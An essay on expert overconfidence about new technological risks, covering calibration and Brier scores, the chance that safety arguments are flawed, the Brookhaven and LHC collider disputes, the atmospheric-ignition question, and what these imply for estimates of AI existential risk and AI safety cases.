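# Expert overconfidence about new technological risks: historical cases and lessons for AI

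## What overconfidence means when a risk is new

Overconfidence means holding a judgment with more certainty than one's record or evidence supports. Psychologists usually measure it with questions whose answers they already know, such as the length of the Nile. Nobody yet knows the answers to questions about a new technology's risks, and the people who understand the technology best are often building it. Some of these experts have called a technology safe when it was not, and others have warned of harms that never came.

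The designers of the hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo in March 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). A decade earlier, bomb physicists had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1974, biologists called a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating new pathogens. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health (*The recombinant DNA controversy*, 1995). In 1993, the computer consultant Peter de Jager, quoted in Slate, wrote "We're accelerating toward disaster" about the Y2K bug, which made software with two-digit years liable to misread the year 2000. After years of costly repairs, 2000 arrived with few serious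 failures.

We can't tell how good these judgments were from the outcomes alone. The bomb's designers might have reasoned carefully and still been surprised, and the biologists might have been right to stop, given what they knew in 1974. Assessing a judgment separately from its result requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Keeping score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected some 63,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. The surveys captured quick intuitions, not finished intelligence work. The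 distinction may matter, because Friedman also cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, and those forecasts were *under*confident.

Experts often give a range instead of a probability ("between 4 and 8 megatons, and I'm 90% sure"). Overprecision is the form of overconfidence in which such ranges are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them too often. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes it from two other things that researchers had treated as the same: overestimating one's own performance, and overrating oneself relative to other people. People often make the opposite of those two errors, underestimating their scores on easy tests and rating themselves below average at juggling, but they rarely give ranges that are too wide. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contained the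 true value less than half the time.

Researchers can measure this with the surprise rate, the share of true values that fall outside the stated ranges. For 90% ranges it should be 10%, but for the people in those experiments it was above 50%. They were mostly answering general-knowledge questions, and whether specialists do better in their own fields is a separate question. Researchers can check this when the true values later become known, and *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyzed roughly 5,000 such expert ranges.

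An overprecise expert can be far too sure that a danger is small or far too sure that it is large. Moore and Healy list several studies in which people overestimated rare dangers, including their own chance of dying in the coming year. Two further terms describe the direction of the error. A false reassurance is a judgment that a risk is negligible or bounded when it is not. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. The second definition is hard to apply mainly because it requires a claim about what would have happened without precautions.

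For a set of probability forecasts the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* each stated probability and *x* each outcome. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Suppose ten new technologies each come with one feared harm, and exactly one of the ten harms occurs. Four assessors gave a probability for each harm in advance.

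| Assessor | Stated probabilities | Harms expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every technology | 1 | 0.090 |
| B | 1% for every technology | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| C | 90% for every technology | 9 | 0.730 |
| D | 90% for the harmful one, 1% for each of the others | 0.99 | 0.001 |

Assessor A is perfectly calibrated but not much help, because A, unlike D, cannot tell the dangerous technology from the safe ones. C raised nine false alarms and receives a much worse score for them. B understated the risk tenfold, yet this barely affects B's score. Disputes about catastrophic risk mostly concern small probabilities, where two forecasts can differ tenfold and still receive nearly the same Brier score.

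The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that gave forecasters no advantage for stating something other than their real belief, and squaring the gap has that effect. His original version also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time, matching how often it rained in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42.

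### Why a single outcome settles so little

Brier's colleagues tried out the score on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods, so they knew within the day whether they had been right, and then they forecast again. People who assess a new technology have no such routine. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* looks for historical cases in which experts weighed whether their own work might cause a catastrophe, and finds five, including AI. Feedback can also take decades. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency study of health hazards, reports that reviewers could mostly rule out harm from using mobile phones for less than ten years but could conclude little about longer use, because many chronic diseases take more than ten years to appear.

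If one expert puts the chance of disaster in each trial of a new technology at 1% and another puts it at 10%, a safe first trial is almost no evidence about whom to believe. The first expert had given that result a probability of 0.99 and the second had given it 0.90, so it favours the lower estimate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer who began with equal trust in the two should now put about 52% on the lower estimate. Twenty independent safe trials provide decent evidence, raising the ratio to (0.99/0.90)²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, and the observer's confidence in the lower estimate to about 87%. If the two estimates had been 0.1% and 1%, the same degree of support would have taken about 210 trials.

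A disaster at the first trial would be stronger evidence, favouring the 10% estimate over the 1% estimate by 10 to 1. It would not prove the 1% estimate wrong, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. The more worried expert had also thought the trial would probably go well.

This result depends on the trials being independent. Suppose instead that the danger turns on one unknown fact of nature, so that either every trial ends in disaster or none does. The first safe trial then settles the fact, and the other nineteen add nothing. Everyone now knows that the technology is safe, but the ratio between the two experts is still 1.1 to 1. People can therefore learn the truth about a hazard and still have little evidence about who judged it better beforehand.

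Extreme estimates are easier to tell apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, that the chance is effectively zero. These cannot both be good readings of the evidence, and a safe outcome would favour LeCun by about 100 to 1. But we can only call the outcome safe if the forecast gives a date by which the catastrophe should have happened, and if the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

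In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come due in a way that lets anyone grade the forecasters. Many of them have records on shorter-term questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a given test score within the year, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on those questions may not carry over to distant and loosely defined events. There is no data yet to show that it does.

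### Three traps in the historical record

With so few forecasts to grade, it is natural to turn to history, and history misleads in some predictable ways.

One of these is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some students read only the account, while others were also told that one of the endings had happened. For most of these groups the stated ending was false, but this made no difference to the effect. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an ending thought it more probable than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students told that the British had won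 gave that ending a 57% probability, compared with 34% among those told nothing. Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they could not fully undo the effect.

The replication record for this famous paper is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the bias. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the paper's fame suggests. Judging experts by what they wrote before the event, and not by what looks obvious afterward, is an easy precaution however large the effect is.

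A second trap is the prevention problem, in which precautions remove the evidence that they were needed. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in *The Prophet’s Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." His example is the warnings in the 1980s about ozone loss and skin cancer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible, which is one reason the disaster never came. A critic had cited its absence as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

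If precautions work almost perfectly, a safe outcome is nearly certain whether the hazard was real or imaginary. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1 to 1, so the outcome is almost worthless as evidence. Better evidence could come, for example, from places that took fewer precautions or from direct tests of the hazard afterwards. Without such evidence, the argument that precautions prevented the harm is too convenient, because anyone who issued a baseless warning can make it too. Forecasts can also make what they predict more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may speed its arrival.

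The third trap is selection bias. Disasters that experts failed to foresee become famous, as do a few absurd panics, but histories rarely cover the technologies that experts correctly called safe. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 alleged examples and accepted four as genuine: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled.

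Hansen and Tickner conclude that such errors are rare next to missed warnings, but their count does not quite support that. They included a case only if regulators had acted and later science showed with high confidence that the original risk was absent. This excludes the scare over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, because no regulator acted on it, though it is plainly a false alarm in the sense used here. More important, most of the 88 alleged mistakes came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation, and a list of alleged mistakes cannot show how often warnings are false. That would require a count of all warnings, including the dull ones, and measuring how often reassurances are false would require a count of all reassurances.

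### Four different questions

People who argue about whether experts were right about a technology are often arguing about different questions: whether it can be done, when it will arrive, how bad the harm could be, and how likely harm is. An expert may answer one of these very well and another very badly.

The three episodes differ in which of these questions were open. Nobody doubted that the Castle Bravo device would explode, but its designers misjudged how large the explosion could be. The biologists of 1974 already had their technique but did not know how likely it was to hurt anyone. With Y2K, the date was certain, and people disagreed about the extent and likelihood of the damage. For advanced AI, all four questions have been open at once, which is part of why estimates differ so much. Sarma and colleagues divide the timing question further, separating technical capability from deployment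 and from the transformation of society. They cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two may sound like the same forecast.

The value of any evidence about expert judgment, whether a historical episode, a set of expert ranges or a record of forecasts, therefore depends on which of the four questions it can help answer. Comparing experts' ranges with known true values can show whether experts misjudge quantities, which bears on how bad a thing could be. A record of safe operation bears on the likelihood of harm, to the extent that the trials were many and independent. A forecaster who correctly predicted what AI systems would be able to do by 2026 has shown some skill at the first two questions, but that record is very little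 evidence of skill at the fourth.

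## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

When a technology has no track record, experts have to estimate the likelihood of harm by argument, and their estimates can be extremely small. In 1999, three physicists calculated that a new particle collider on Long Island had at most a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. Nobody could check that estimate against outcomes, and far more than two in a billion physics papers contain mistakes.

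Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability all things considered:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

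The second half of the formula covers argument failure, where the reasoning behind the estimate is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and they suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in that case is also one in a thousand. The first half of the formula contributes about one in a billion, and the second contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Calling the catastrophe impossible would set P(X | A) to zero but leave the second half unchanged, so the total would still be about one in a million.

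*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) draws the same distinction for arguments in general. The effect is this large only for tiny probabilities. With the same two guesses, a reported risk of 10% would become 9.99%.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues sort argument failures by where they occur. The theory is the general science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, for example by settling which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. The chance that the argument is sound is then:

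P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

An argument that is 99.9% reliable at each stage still has about a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere.

Their example of a theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin reasoned from the planet's temperature and how it conducts heat, and got between 20 and 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. He had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the problem. If a physicist left out radioactivity today, that would be a model failure, like the one Castle Bravo's designers made when they neglected a reaction that their theory covered.

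Software provides many examples of calculation errors. For nine years, Java's standard libraries included a widely used search routine with an undiscovered bug that appeared only when the routine searched very large lists. The routine had worked in ordinary use, but that is a poor test of how a program behaves under extreme conditions, which calculations about global catastrophes often involve.

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong roughly 1–2% of the times they give a drug. In a sample of papers from *Nature*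 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

These figures make one in a thousand a reasonable guess for P(not A), though still a guess. Retractions undercount serious flaws, because many flawed papers stay in print. On the other hand, a paper with a rounding error usually reaches the right conclusion, and physicists check a report about the end of the world more carefully than most papers are checked. But those physicists may be hoping for a particular answer, and people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they hoped for.

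### The Brookhaven collider

The collider on Long Island was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. Wilczek thought a disaster "not plausible", but the comment prompted many press inquiries. As *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, the laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters.

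The feared strangelet would have a negative charge, so it would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for this. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to pose a risk, their stable form must be negatively charged, and heavy-ion collisions must be able to make them. Theory counted against all four. The physicists also had evidence from the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei over five billion years without turning it into strange matter.

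Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet it made would be moving very fast and would probably break up in the next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest and might survive.

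Dar and colleagues therefore looked to space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on, much as particles do in a collider. They estimated how often heavy nuclei collide this way and how many slow strangelets would have built up over ten billion years. Magnetic fields and thin gas would hold these strangelets in place until they ended up in new stars. A dangerous strangelet would then destroy its star in something like a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet therefore had to be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its chance of making one was below two in a billion per year. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

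Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had just a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated bound. This comparison is a bit unfair to the physicists, because an argument can be flawed without a disaster occurring. For the possibility of error to add two in a billion to the risk, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be about one in 1.5 million. That is a low threshold, but whether the actual chance exceeds it depends on how plausible killer strangelets were to begin with. Dar and colleagues also made pessimistic choices throughout, so their conclusion could still hold despite a small error.

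The physicist Adrian Kent criticized both the assumptions and the interpretation in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). Playing devil's advocate, he supposed that strangelets decay after some time between a microsecond and a million years. Almost all of those made in space would then decay before reaching a star, while one made at Brookhaven could last long enough to do damage, so the supernova evidence would be worthless. Kent didn't think this likely. He argued that anyone who claims a bound of two in a billion needs comparable confidence in every assumption behind it, and that nobody had justified such confidence.

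Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considered what the bound would mean if it were valid. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allows a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which multiplied by six billion people gives up to 120 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. To be consistent with British rules on radioactive waste, the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The remark about 500 million years was also wrong, because the bound allows a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point during so long a run.

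De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. It would be absurd if the result, 120 expected deaths, were an estimate, but Kent says explicitly that it is a ceiling and that the true risk may well be zero. Kent was asking whether the bound was reassuring enough by itself, as several physicists had said, and I think it plainly wasn't.

The Brookhaven panel had also overreached. According to Kent, the panel wrote in the first version of its report that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after he criticized them, and it concedes in the revised report that sufficiently odd assumptions can defeat both the Moon and the supernova evidence. Jaffe and colleagues reply that these assumptions do not make dangerous strangelets more likely. They are right that a flaw in a bound removes reassurance without adding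 danger. But without the bounds, their case rests on theory, where a mistake like Kelvin's is hardest to see. Kent's own paper misstated one of the panel's bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another flaw in the safety argument. Observers can only find themselves in places that have survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us whether cosmic catastrophes were rare or we had been very lucky. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave no one to observe it. The Brookhaven panel had put the risk of RHIC causing vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶ because some 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had not done so.

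Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They used this to derive a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, and then a limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators. The second limit is reassuring, but it is more than twenty orders of magnitude weaker than the panel's figure.

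The replacement argument also drew objections. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the calculation counted dangers to a planet from before it formed, when an asteroid could not have destroyed it. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date mainly for vacuum decay, where the objection is weaker. Kent also disputed the inference from natural catastrophes to accelerators. In this small literature, capable people made errors in far more than one in a thousand arguments, though none of the errors turned out to hide a real danger.

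### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions of the right kind. A 2003 CERN report concluded that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accepted but had never observed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned new work.

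In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano give several arguments for safety. They begin with the reasons to expect a microscopic black hole to vanish almost instantly, then suppose that these reasons are wrong.

A black hole that did not evaporate would usually start with an electric charge, because it would form from quarks, which carry charge. Cosmic rays would have been making the same objects for billions of years, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. This argument would fail only if the black holes lost their charge without evaporating, but both processes depend on much the same quantum physics.

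Giddings and Mangano then suppose that this happens anyway. Fast neutral black holes from cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival would not show that a slow one from the collider, which might stay inside, is safe. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity, strengthened by the extra dimensions, returns to its normal form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop them, long ago, but astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance. Where they were unsure, they assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and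 the slowest in the stars.

Layers like these can greatly reduce P(not A). If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. But if there were also a one-in-10,000 chance of an error common to all three, that error would account for nearly all of the risk. The arguments from evaporation and charge are connected too, but in a way that makes it less likely that both fail. If the quantum physics behind evaporation is wrong, black holes probably keep their charge as well, and the Earth and Sun have already survived charged black holes.

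CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), drew on this work and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Four of the five physicists who wrote it belonged to CERN's own theory division. Ellis later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", which Johnson takes as a sign that the research was meant to reach a predetermined result. That may be so, but the record would look much the same if the physicists had been right from the start and had kept repairing the argument as critics found gaps. The work also has to be repeated for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) did this for a proposed successor with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

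Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but did not think it should be treated as conclusive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no adequate case for a figure that low. The LHC has since run safely for years, but that record cannot settle a dispute about risks this small.

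### Three objections

Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply is less convincing for a collider, because someone has described a mechanism, however far-fetched. The better reply there is that the formula only corrects a probability, and deciding what to do also requires weighing the benefits. Kent grants that basic physics might one day contribute to a discovery that saves many lives.

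A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Only this number changes in the table. The reported risk stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
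| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The thousandfold increase in the original example therefore depends on a number that Ord and colleagues chose for illustration. A sensible starting point for that number is the probability we would have given before seeing the argument, since a flawed argument should leave us roughly where we were. For strangelets, that means estimating how likely the four conditions were on general grounds. Physicists can do this roughly, but not to nine decimal places. The formula is most useful for showing that the small reported probability contributes little to the total risk.

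The remaining objection is that doubt should cut both ways, and it should. Ord and colleagues agree that the formula is symmetric: uncertainty pushes their estimates up only because they chose cases where the reported risk was almost zero. Take an argument that a technology has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and the danger would otherwise be 5%, then:

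P(X) = (0.90 × 0.50) + (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.475

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at 90%, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case we would put the risk at 5%. The overall risk is then 47.5%. If the argument had put the risk at 1% instead, the same doubts would raise the estimate to 3%. In both cases the estimate moves toward the 5% we would believe without the argument.

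Ord and colleagues also apply the test to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the reported estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Arguments about AI

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this kind of doubt to an argument that AI is dangerous. The paper defends the case that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, but accepts that a demanding form of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, would defeat that case if it were true. It holds that its conclusion survives because this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it to zero. But this only supports the claim that the risk is above zero, which few people would dispute and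 which doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend on reducing it.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Eminent researchers disagreed about the risk, and Price asks whether those dismissing it had realistically estimated the chance that they were wrong. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on an acceptable risk.

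This principle helps decide which risks deserve attention, but it cannot show that a risk is large. It puts a heavier burden of proof on someone who wants to ignore a risk than on someone who wants to investigate it, which seems right when investigating takes little effort. It is harder to say who should bear the burden when the proposed precaution, such as halting a useful technology, has serious drawbacks of its own.

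AI developers face this problem when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, an argument that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The argument has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole, and Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very hard to reach. With 30 components at the same 99.3%, confidence in the whole would be only 81%. Like the LHC physicists, they suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one of them fails.

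Even 95% confidence in a safety case can leave a substantial risk. If a flawed case meant a 10% chance of serious harm, the 5% chance that the case is flawed would contribute a 0.5% risk of that harm, far higher than any risk discussed in the collider debate.

For estimates of existential risk from AI, the formula usually matters less than it did for colliders, because many of the stated risks are already several percent. Price similarly says that worries about chasing tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Suppose an argument gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The overall risk is then between 4.995% and 5.095%, however likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed.

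Arguments about AI are much less reliable than that. If the same argument implied a 5% risk but had an even chance of being flawed, the overall risk would be 12.5% if the danger were otherwise 20%, and 3% if it were otherwise 1%. These differences from 5% matter, but they are only factors of roughly two or three, and even a 3% risk calls for serious attention under almost any policy. The dispute is then mostly about whether the arguments are any good, which the formula cannot settle.

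Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong matters more when the argument gives an extreme probability. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe, and would put the chance at 5% if the argument is wrong. They should estimate the risk at about one in 2,000. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe, and would also put the chance at 5% if the argument is wrong, should lower their estimate to about 90%. The first person's estimate rises from zero to about 5,000 times Price's aviation limit, while the second person will probably go on recommending the same policies.

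## Nuclear tests: one calculation that held and one that failed

In 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb might set fire to the air. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists and officers wrongly predicted both how powerful the Castle Bravo bomb would be and where its fallout would land, though the usual account of these failures is not quite accurate.

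### Setting fire to the air

Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was worried about fusion, in which light nuclei collide and combine. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion needs enormous heat, and a fission bomb would supply it. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

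Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, they concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air could not ignite. Hans Bethe, meanwhile, calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He remembered that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his result, and that Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski check it in much more detail.

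By the time of the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, the danger of igniting the atmosphere had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi was offering bets on it. But when James Conant, one of the project's senior officials, saw the flash, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

The surviving report, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier one in 1943, but it is unclear how closely the later argument follows it. The wartime case for safety may have been weaker. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

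In 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to heated air with the energy the air would lose. Suppose a bomb has heated some air until its nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse. The most productive reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), which the resulting nuclei carry off as motion. They share this energy with other nuclei in collisions, which keeps the gas hot. But some of it passes to electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays remove it, and they found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They also considered a heated region so large that the X-rays could not get out, and found that the radiation would take up so much energy that fusion could never keep the region hot enough.

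They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it is above 1, the burning dies out. They deliberately chose a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", assuming that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy would stay nearby. Even then the safety factor stayed above 1, though it fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV.

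The small safety factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees and far hotter than any bomb could make the air. In a public article, Bethe (1946) put the temperature in the air or water around a bomb at roughly one million degrees. Even at 20 million degrees, as in the centre of an ordinary star, he calculated that the fusion of ordinary hydrogen would be too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that electrons in so large a fireball would also lose energy in a second way.

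The 1946 report was less confident than Bethe. It acknowledged a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to do that work, though nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

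These measurements are much better evidence for the physicists' judgment than the single safe test at Trinity, because they tested the assumption that the argument depended on and showed that it was conservative.

### Compton's odds

Most retellings of this story include a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. Other versions put the odds at three in a million, which is nine times as high.

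Neither figure comes from the 1946 report, which compares rates of energy and contains no probabilities. Such odds would also be hard to derive from the physics. A figure "slightly less" than a round number sounds more like a limit Compton had set for acceptable risk than the result of a calculation.

The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In 1991, however, Bethe said that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and was still worried when he gave the interview. If this later account is right, Buck may have understood Compton correctly.

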